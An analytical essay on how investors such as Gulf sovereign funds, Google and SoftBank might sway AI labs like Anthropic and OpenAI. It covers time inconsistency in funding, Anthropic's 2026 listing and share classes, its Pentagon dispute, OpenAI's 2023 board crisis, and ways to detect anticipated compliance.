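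Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* argued that the funds were unlikely to turn away from the United States, because no company elsewhere could replace Anthropic or OpenAI. This makes it hard for a Gulf state to pressure American AI companies as a group. A single lab is less protected, since a fund annoyed with Anthropic can invest in OpenAI instead.

### Why it gets harder to hold firm

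Amodei's plan to "hold firm" has a weakness that economists call time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

Suppose a lab has $20 billion and can sign a computing contract for either $20 billion or $25 billion. A fund has hinted that it will invest $5 billion next year. The extra capacity would be worth $1 billion to the lab after costs. If the fund makes a demand before the lab signs, the lab can refuse, choose the smaller contract and lose at most that $1 billion.

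Now suppose the lab signs the larger contract, and the fund makes its demand a month before the last payment is due. If the lab refuses and can't find the $5 billion elsewhere, it must break the contract or sell shares quickly at a low price, either of which would cost it, say, $4 billion. Even if its chief executive's promise was sincere, the lab would now make a concession costing $2 billion that it would have refused in the first case. A fund that understands this will wait until the lab has signed before making its demand.

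The lab can protect itself by signing only contracts it can already pay for, which means giving up the $1 billion gain. It can also get a binding commitment from the fund before it signs.

Anthropic has mostly raised money well before spending it. When it listed, it had committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The listing left it with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Even with no revenue, that would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate. The payments will grow, and Anthropic can't cancel most of its large cloud contracts, but at the end of 2026 no single investor's refusal to invest would have forced it to break one.

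OpenAI has a smaller financial cushion. It was on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The $122 billion from its earlier round would cover both years if the investors pay all of it, so OpenAI could probably survive a failed round this winter, but it would reach the end of 2027 with little to spare. Its forecast assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion, and by late November revenue was running about 20% below the company's internal target.

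### Ways to make refusing cheaper

An investor's informal leverage depends on its share of the next funding round. Capping how much of the lab an investor can own, as Anthropic reportedly did when it kept venture firms below 2%, does not directly limit that share. GIC could have supplied as much as 15% of one round while owning about 1% of the company. A better rule would cap each investor's share of every round and count all the funds of one state together. With a 5% cap, no government could put more than $1.5 billion into a $30 billion round, and other investors could usually replace that amount if it withdrew. But a lab would be most tempted to drop the rule in a bad round, when it would need the protection most. OpenAI could not have applied a 5% cap in the autumn of 2026 without giving up billions of dollars that it was struggling to find elsewhere.

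Non-voting shares do even less to protect a lab from an investor's refusal to invest, because refusing doesn't require votes. They help later, when the lab no longer needs the money and the shareholder has no votes with which to influence it.

Public promises can make it harder for a lab to give in to investors. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is too broad to constrain the company much. If Anthropic shelved a report on surveillance, nobody could show that it had bent to pressure, because the company could always give another reason for the delay.

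A narrower promise would bind Anthropic more tightly. It could, for example, name the countries where it will never build a training cluster, and outsiders could check, because a large data center is hard to hide. It could also promise to publish every request from an investor that concerns its policies. A fund that knew about this promise would have less reason to ask, and Anthropic's managers could truthfully say that they were bound by it. But neither promise would cover anticipated compliance, in which the investor makes no request.

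Anthropic's founders control the company, so shareholders can't overrule them when they refuse a demand. As thezvi pointed out, new funding rounds won't dilute that control, because the founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company issues. Losing an investor could still hurt them, though, and Adam Neumann's votes did not help him when WeWork ran short of cash.

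The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, would offer some further protection if the founders themselves wanted to please an investor. But by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees also couldn't object to a quiet concession unless they learned about it.

Firm commitments reduce an investor's leverage more directly, provided they really are firm. Google's purchase of Anthropic shares in November partly fulfilled an obligation it had taken on earlier in the year, according to a filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. Nvidia's $100 billion arrangement with OpenAI was much looser, and most of the money never arrived. A lab that plans its spending around an announcement alone has little more protection than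 one that relies on an investor's hint.

Even a signed commitment may fail when a company most needs the money. Technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, but only if its public share sale went through, Financial Express reported. WeWork's banks had put the same kind of condition on their $6 billion loan. If Anthropic's sale had collapsed, it would have lost the $26 billion along with the proceeds of the sale, though with more than $130 billion in hand it would not have been in WeWork's position.

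A lab reduces investors' leverage most completely by not needing their money. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times the figure a year earlier, and thezvi calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Relying on revenue makes a lab dependent on customers, who can also leave, but Anthropic's five largest customers together accounted for only about a quarter of its revenue, and none for more than a tenth. By comparison, three investors supplied 90% of OpenAI's money in early 2026.

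### Anthropic sells shares to the public

By November 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU. Anthropic proposed an IPO price of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Bankers and investors had recently been discussing $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* now looked optimistic for having described Anthropic in June, when it filed its first confidential papers, as one of the few companies that could go public in any market at any time.

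Demand was strong. On November 18 Anthropic set the final price at $83, above its range, and increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic raised $79.4 billion of this by selling about 956 million new shares, and the founders sold the rest for about $2 billion. With the $26 billion from technology companies, Anthropic received roughly $105 billion before fees. The banks could also buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

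The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. Press reports valued the company at from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, depending on whether they used the opening or closing price and whether they counted employees' options. Sold at the closing price, the new shares would have raised another $13.5 billion. Companies often price a listing low on purpose, but a company short of buyers can't afford to do so on this scale.

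About half the institutions that asked for shares got none, The Irish Times reported. One disappointed investor called the process "a joke." Altimeter, which had co-led the Series H, wanted as much as $5 billion of the shares, but that would have been only 6% of the sale. An investor who threatened to stay out would have had little leverage, because others wanted the shares.

Buyers got little say in return. Anthropic has five classes of shares, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* described from the prospectus:

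| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a narrow set of issues |

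If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears without payment and their control ends. Until then, the founders can still narrowly outvote all Class A shareholders combined on ordinary matters.

Seven companies bought the $26 billion of Class N shares, at the same price the public paid. Nvidia and Google each bought $10 billion; AMD, $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, $1 billion each; and the chipmaker TSMC, $500 million. Anthropic depends on several of them for chips or data centers. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, about twelve times what Google invested in the listing. Threatening to delay computing power would give Google far more leverage over Anthropic than threatening not to buy shares.

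Google would also have a lot to lose, because it would be hurting one of its largest customers and the value of its own 13.7% stake, worth well over $150 billion. Each side therefore depends heavily on the other. Anthropic has spread the risk by buying from several suppliers, but one of them, SpaceX, also owns the rival lab xAI. A supplier like this can have leverage over a lab without owning any of its shares. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

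### Whom a listed lab has to please

If MGX sold its whole stake in Anthropic over a critical report, Anthropic would still have its $230 billion. Investors traded $86 billion of Anthropic shares on the first day, so the market could probably absorb even a stake of more than $20 billion if MGX sold it gradually.

Anthropic has also indicated that the listing was probably its last equity sale for the foreseeable future, The Irish Times reported. If so, investors have no future round to skip, which removes the main source of the soft power Amodei expected. But Anthropic may change its mind. It listed computing and infrastructure among the uses for the new money, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026), and its commitments are almost four times its cash. If revenue disappoints, it may have to sell shares again when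 investors have lost interest in AI.

It is more likely to borrow. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Lenders usually write their demands, such as a limit on further debt, into a contract, and have no claim to more if the company meets them. But a lab that has to renew its loans regularly faces much the same problem as one that has to fill funding rounds.

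State investors can also stay involved by financing data centers. In August Anthropic formed a partnership with GIC and Macquarie Asset Management to develop them, The Business Times reported. GIC can no longer put pressure on Anthropic by staying out of a private funding round, but it might hesitate to fund the next site, though nothing suggests that it has. If a Gulf fund made a similar deal, a company that had escaped the fund's influence as a shareholder could come to depend on it for computing power, the resource Amodei was most anxious to protect.

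Public shareholders have less individual power than investors in a private round, but they mostly want the same thing, a rising share price. Even with the founders' votes, Anthropic's managers can't ignore this entirely, because employees receive part of their pay in shares and each founder still owns stock worth many billions. The founders' stock sales should make them somewhat harder to pressure personally. They received an average of well over $200 million each in cash, so they are unlikely to end up like Foley of Peloton, whose bank wanted more collateral as his shares fell.

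Anthropic may have adjusted the tone of its prospectus for the new audience. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and told buyers not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms". A prospectus is also a poor guide to what a company believes, because lawyers write much of it to prevent lawsuits.

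The evidence from OpenAI is clearer, though the company hasn't listed yet. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo to prepare for "increasing scrutiny" as a public company and made revenue the most important business metric. OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers before offering them to everyone. NTV reported that Brockman also wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months. He told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business and resist those that "get in the way of the mission."

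Many of the people whose scrutiny he expected don't own OpenAI shares yet, so the company is adjusting to investors it hopes to attract. The new priorities would suit almost any investor, so the memo shows how strong commercial pressure can be even before a company goes public, but it doesn't show how much leverage any one fund has.

OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). It had considered 2026, but Altman said in September that a listing would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time to work on safety. The market was also turning against AI shares that autumn, so safety may not have been the only reason. If safety was the main reason, the decision was awkward, because it avoided the demands of public shareholders but left OpenAI seeking money that autumn from a much smaller group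 of investors, most prominently the UAE's funds.

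## What happened when investors wanted something from AI labs

Investors rarely disagree publicly with AI labs over anything but price, so few episodes show what their informal leverage can achieve. Two are well documented. In early 2026, Anthropic defied the Pentagon while many of its investors wanted a settlement. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and the company's main investors wanted him back. In both cases, the investors lacked the votes to decide the outcome, but people at the lab were counting on more of their money.

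### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the US military had never covered using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. But the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the conflict to at least early December 2025, when Amodei had a tense meeting with the military's chief technology officer.

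In late February, defense officials gave Amodei a deadline and threatened to cancel the contract, invoke a Cold War law that would give the military more authority over Anthropic's products, or label the company a supply-chain risk. That label normally goes to foreign adversaries, according to *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Amodei (2026) answered in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

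Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. The label was far more dangerous, because Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia works with the military and also sells Anthropic essential chips.

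Many of Anthropic's investors wanted its fight with the Pentagon to end. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials instead of cultivating them, and one person familiar with the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." The investors mainly wanted to stop the Pentagon from banning Claude at all its contractors. Reuters did not report that any of them had told Amodei to drop the two limits or threatened to withhold money. Several lobbied the Trump administration instead.

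The six investors who spoke to Mathews disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap opposed Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but was disappointed that the company had made a national security matter public. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Some of the six had invested indirectly, through special vehicles, and one had recently sold. Mathews judged that the largest investors would have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

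Those large investors said almost nothing in public. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence. Albergotti also reported that Anthropic came up when Jassy met Hegseth, and that Jassy declined to take the company's side. Amazon was less neutral than Jassy's answer suggests, since a trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon that week to express concern about the label, though the letter didn't name Anthropic.

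None of these investors had the votes or board seats to overrule Amodei, but they had money that Anthropic wanted. Its employees were selling shares to investors, and a stock market listing seemed likely. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, described the company's dependence on investors in a court declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors and earned a little over $5 billion in revenue in its entire history. If investors stopped investing, Rao wrote, Anthropic would be "unable to train the next generation of models."

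Few labs have admitted their dependence so plainly. But Rao was supporting a lawsuit in which Anthropic had to show that the government was doing it serious harm, so he had reason to make the danger sound large. By the end of June, Anthropic had used only about $9.4 billion of all the money it had raised, according to figures thezvi quoted from the prospectus. If investors had already paid in most of the $60 billion, the company had something like $50 billion in hand when Rao wrote and could have gone a long time without a new investor.

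The $60 billion already invested, which Axios described as at risk, gave investors very little leverage because they could not take it back.

Anthropic kept both limits, on surveillance and on weapons. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced on March 5 that the company would challenge the label in court. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post, offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, and wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon had much more in common than they had differences. Amodei changed his tone but not the company's position on either limit, though The Times of India called the apology a complete U-turn.

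At most, the investors won the change of tone. They had complained about Amodei's diplomacy, and he became more diplomatic the day after Reuters reported their complaints. That would fit the earlier bargaining model, in which an investor with modest leverage gets small favors but not large ones. But Amodei had other good reasons to apologize. Talks with the Pentagon were continuing, his company was about to go to court, and the leaked post had embarrassed him.

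### How much the refusal proves

Twelve weeks after the apology, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times the February figure. Iconiq co-led the round, Lightspeed joined it, and Amazon supplied $5 billion that it had committed earlier. Investors who had wanted a settlement invested even though there was none.

This is evidence against strong leverage. The investors were worried about their own money and could reach Anthropic's executives whenever they liked. If the hope of future funding gave investors strong influence over a lab's policies, we would expect Anthropic to have at least looked for a way to weaken the limits. Instead, it kept them despite a presidential order and a threat to much of its business.

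The dispute may still have cost Anthropic something in the May round. In February investors valued the company at about 27 times its annualized revenue, which was then about $14 billion. In May they valued it at about 21 times, on revenue of more than $47 billion. The drop doesn't show that the Pentagon's label lowered the price, because investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows and fast growth becomes harder to sustain, but nobody can say what Anthropic would have raised if it had settled.

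The refusal is weak evidence of how a lab with stalled sales would act, because Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly. Annualized revenue had reached $19 billion by early March and more than doubled again by May. A company growing that fast can replace almost any investor, and the abundance of capital in 2026 made it even easier.

Anthropic's investors also had no common demand, whereas nearly everyone with money to offer WeWork wanted Adam Neumann gone. Some Anthropic investors wanted a compromise, and others admired the refusal. Reuters reported that some thought giving in publicly would alienate employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of Amodei's stance. O'Brien and Toropin saw the same risk with the specialists Anthropic needed to recruit. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. An investor who cared only about profit could therefore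 have wanted Anthropic to hold firm.

Finally, the dispute did not involve the investors Amodei had worried about in his memo. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) had bought shares in February, weeks before the deadline, but there is no public record of either fund making a demand about the Pentagon. Amodei had feared that a Gulf fund might ask for a data center. Such a request would probably reach him in private, without employees, customers and rival labs' staff encouraging him to refuse.

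The label remained in place after the fundraising ended. A California judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained that contractors using Anthropic's models in government work face legal risk in the meantime. A few days later, investors asked for far more of Anthropic's shares than it was selling. Rao had feared that investors and customers would scare each other away, but by then investors evidently found the label tolerable.

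### OpenAI's board against its investors

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board reversed itself within five days, which people often cite as proof that investors run AI labs regardless of the terms in their legal documents.

OpenAI's investors had no formal way to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors were bound by its mission, and none of them represented an investor. Microsoft had pledged about $13 billion and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Three groups then pressured the board, and each could withhold something different.

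| Group | What it could withhold or offer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Computing power, the unpaid part of its investment, jobs for OpenAI's staff | Pressed for Altman's return, then offered to hire him and his colleagues |
| Thrive Capital | A planned purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion | Pressed for Altman's return while the purchase was still incomplete |
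| Employees | Their work | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave |

Thrive, a venture firm, was leading a group of investors who had agreed to buy shares from OpenAI's employees. The money would have gone to the employees, so losing it would not have left OpenAI short of cash for computing, and Thrive had little direct leverage over the board. But many employees were about to sell their shares at a high price, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Thrive's influence therefore depended on the employees, whom the board could not do without.

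Microsoft had more direct power, but most of it came from its computers and its license to OpenAI's technology, not from future investment. Its most effective move was to offer jobs to almost the entire staff, which made their threat to leave together believable. They could also have continued much of the same work under Microsoft's license, which a rival such as Google lacked even though it could have paid the salaries.

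The order of events suggests that the employees mattered most. Investors and executives pressed the board throughout the first weekend. The directors held out and on Sunday night appointed an interim chief executive from outside the company. On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to reinstate him.

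This doesn't cleanly separate the employees from the investors, though. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman just before the letter appeared, and the share sale gave many signatories a financial reason to sign. Others were loyal to Altman, angry that the board had explained so little, or afraid of being left behind when their colleagues went. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed, and money is unlikely to explain why.

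The directors also won concessions. Altman returned without his board seat and agreed to an outside investigation, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The British competition authority later concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them, which is consistent with how they unfolded.

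Anthropic's employees were also selling shares to investors when Amodei refused the Pentagon in 2026. At OpenAI, the pending share sale and the staff's loyalty to Altman both worked against the board. At Anthropic, some employees stood to lose money from a long fight, but the company's limits on surveillance and weapons were part of why many of them worked there. In both cases, the side with strong staff support prevailed. Two episodes can't establish a rule, but an investor would be wise to learn what a lab's employees think before making a request they might hear about.

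### Funding with the condition written down

OpenAI's later investors made restructuring an explicit term of their deal because the company limited their returns and sat under a nonprofit with no duty to make them money.

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, the largest private fundraising in history up to that time. That amount would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

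OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, about two months early. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its owners' profits, and investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. SoftBank finished paying in December.

OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure, although SoftBank's money is an obvious explanation for the timing. OpenAI expected to raise far more than $40 billion in the following years, and few investors would commit such sums to a company that capped their profits. It had been considering a change before the October 2024 investors wrote their condition, so the condition probably didn't create OpenAI's desire to restructure, but it did set a deadline and make missing it expensive.

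State officials pushed for a different outcome. OpenAI had planned to free the company from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept formal control through its power to appoint the company's directors, along with a stake of about 26%. The revised plan still gave investors the change in how OpenAI shares its profits, and SoftBank accepted it and paid in full.

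The written condition also protected OpenAI, because SoftBank could not wait for the restructuring and then ask for a friendlier safety policy before paying. It helps outsiders too, since anyone who reads the term can check whether the lab complied and argue about why. If SoftBank had only hinted that it preferred a different structure, the same restructuring would have looked like OpenAI's own idea.

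### Anthropic's positions before and after Gulf investment

If Gulf money has softened Anthropic's politics, its public positions might show it. Comparing its positions before and after early September 2025, when Semafor reported that the QIA had joined the Series F, could miss earlier changes. Anthropic had decided to seek Gulf money by July, and a company can start adjusting as soon as it hopes for an investment. Amodei's July 2025 memo is therefore the best record of what Anthropic thought before it had a Gulf shareholder, though it dates from when Anthropic began hoping for one.

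WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* quotes the memo, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "vociferously pushed" against large data centers in the Middle East. He opposed both these data centers and the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China because he thought authoritarian governments could use AI for military advantage. A spokesperson told WIRED that the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil.

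| Subject | By July 2025 | After September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Opposed H20 sales | Asked Congress and the White House for tighter controls |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Lobbied against large ones | Supported exporting American AI systems, with no mention of the Gulf in its main policy paper |
| Authoritarian states | Warned about them in general | Still warned about them in general, with detailed criticism only of China |

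Anthropic did not soften its position on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee in December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. In his February 2026 statement on the Pentagon, Amodei again cited the company's support for export controls and said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, asked for more money to enforce the controls and for an end to several loopholes.

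But these positions are a poor test of Gulf influence, because there is no evidence that the QIA or MGX objects to strict controls on China. A Gulf government might even benefit if the controls leave more chips for its own data centers.

Gulf data centers are a better test, because Gulf governments want them badly. Anthropic's public emphasis has changed here. In *2028* it urged the Trump administration to promote American AI hardware and models around the world, and argued for "locking in trusted American infrastructure" before China could offer its own. It objected to foreign data centers only because Chinese labs rent American chips in them, and its example was in Southeast Asia. An American-run cluster in Abu Dhabi that kept Chinese customers out would fit these recommendations, but not the earlier view that frontier development belongs on American soil.

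Gulf shareholders are one possible reason Anthropic stopped campaigning on the Gulf, but there are other possible reasons. By July 2025, before any Gulf fund had bought shares from the company, Amodei thought Anthropic had already lost this argument. He wrote in the memo that other labs seemed to consider it fine to run their largest training jobs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The administration had also made exporting American AI a policy. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court when it published the paper, and may have wanted to agree with the White House about something.

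Anthropic has not formally reversed its position on authoritarian regimes. It still supports limiting their ability to develop and deploy AI, according to its policy page. Read literally, that covers the UAE as well as China.

### The charge that Anthropic condemns Beijing and spares Abu Dhabi

The Intercept published its article on Anthropic's Abu Dhabi investor on June 6, 2026, three weeks after the policy paper and nine days after Anthropic announced MGX's latest purchase. The article is correct in its central point that Anthropic described Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang in detail but never mentioned its own Gulf shareholders.

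The original documents make Anthropic look somewhat better than the article does. The Intercept presented the paper as an argument about authoritarian governments in general. Anthropic did write in general terms, but it also explained why it concentrated on China. It called China the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly skilled labs close to the frontier. The UAE has no comparable labs. Anthropic's reasoning is open to dispute, but the article doesn't mention it.

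The article ends with Amodei's remark that Anthropic gains "a very large benefit" from Gulf capital, but it omits the start of his sentence. In the memo, as WIRED quoted it, the sentence begins "If we want to stay on the frontier." Without that condition, Amodei seems to be admitting that he simply wants the money, rather than making the argument about competition that runs through the whole memo. He also answered the charge of hypocrisy in advance, writing in the memo that it was consistent to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then, if that failed and everyone else did it, to do it reluctantly oneself.

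That answer covers taking the money. It doesn't cover keeping quiet about the investor, and Anthropic's silence does resemble what anticipated compliance would produce.

*2028* does not discuss Russia or Iran either, and neither government is among Anthropic's known investors, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic left out the UAE because of its funding. The omission would be striking if Anthropic had criticized every authoritarian state except those that fund it, but the paper is about competition with one such state and criticizes only that one. A fairer test would be a document in which the UAE plainly belongs, such as a survey of governments that use AI to monitor their citizens.

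The timing also counts slightly in Anthropic's favor. It published a long attack on authoritarian uses of AI two weeks before it announced a funding round that included MGX. A company worried about offending its Gulf investors could easily have waited until June. But MGX may not have minded a paper aimed at Beijing, and an earlier draft may have been blunter about the Gulf.

### Telling anticipated compliance from a free choice

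Anticipated compliance looks like a free choice from outside, so a lab's silence is weak evidence of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that a lab is holding back criticism of a shareholder's government. If it is, the chance that it will publish nothing critical this year is 95%. If it isn't, the chance is still 80%, because companies seldom criticize any particular government. After a year of silence, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 23%.

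An internal record could change the estimate much more. Suppose that if the lab is holding back, a search of its files has a 30% chance of finding a message telling staff to avoid the subject because of the investor. If the lab isn't holding back, the chance is 1%, perhaps because one nervous manager wrote such a message and everyone else ignored it. Finding the message would raise the original 20% estimate to about 88%. Finding nothing would lower it only to 15%, because people who hold back usually don't need to write down why.

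Some records would be particularly informative:

- **Dated drafts of policy papers.** If an early draft of *2028* had listed Gulf data centers among the dangers and a later one had not, the edit history would show who removed them and when.
- **Lists of reviewers.** A lab's finance staff have little reason to read a paper on surveillance. If they began to review such papers when a sovereign fund became a likely investor, someone thought the two were connected.
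- **Publication calendars.** One delay means little, but a lab that repeatedly moved awkward papers until after its funding rounds had closed would be hard to defend.
- **Notes of investor meetings.** These would show whether a fund had raised a subject, which would separate a hint from a guess about what the fund might want.
- **Budgets.** A spending plan that already counted on a particular fund's next investment would show that the lab had something to lose.

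Outsiders seldom see these dealings, and even a list of investors can be incomplete. Anthropic named MGX among the significant investors in its Series H but did not name the QIA, which also took part, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Someone who relied on Anthropic's announcement alone to compare its statements about Qatar with its funding would have missed the QIA's investment.

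Regulators and courts can obtain more information. The British competition authority looked for commercial deference to Google. It would be just as practical to look for political deference to a Gulf fund, but no regulator has an obvious duty to do so. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's label made public Rao's account of Anthropic's dependence on investors, but only because the account helped the company's case.

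Reporters obtained both Amodei's memo on Gulf money and his angry post about the Pentagon, so Anthropic evidently struggles to keep sensitive messages secret. If its managers had circulated an order to go easy on the UAE, there is a fair chance that someone would have leaked it by now. The absence of such a leak is mild evidence that no such order exists. It is much weaker evidence that no two colleagues discussed the matter privately, and no evidence about whether an employee thought of studying Emirati surveillance and decided not to propose it.

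To find that employee, a researcher would have to ask current and former staff, anonymously, which projects they had considered and dropped. The answers would be most informative if the researcher also asked staff at labs without Gulf investors. The questions would have to cover both Xinjiang and Abu Dhabi, so that the researcher didn't mistake a general reluctance to write about governments for deference to one of them.
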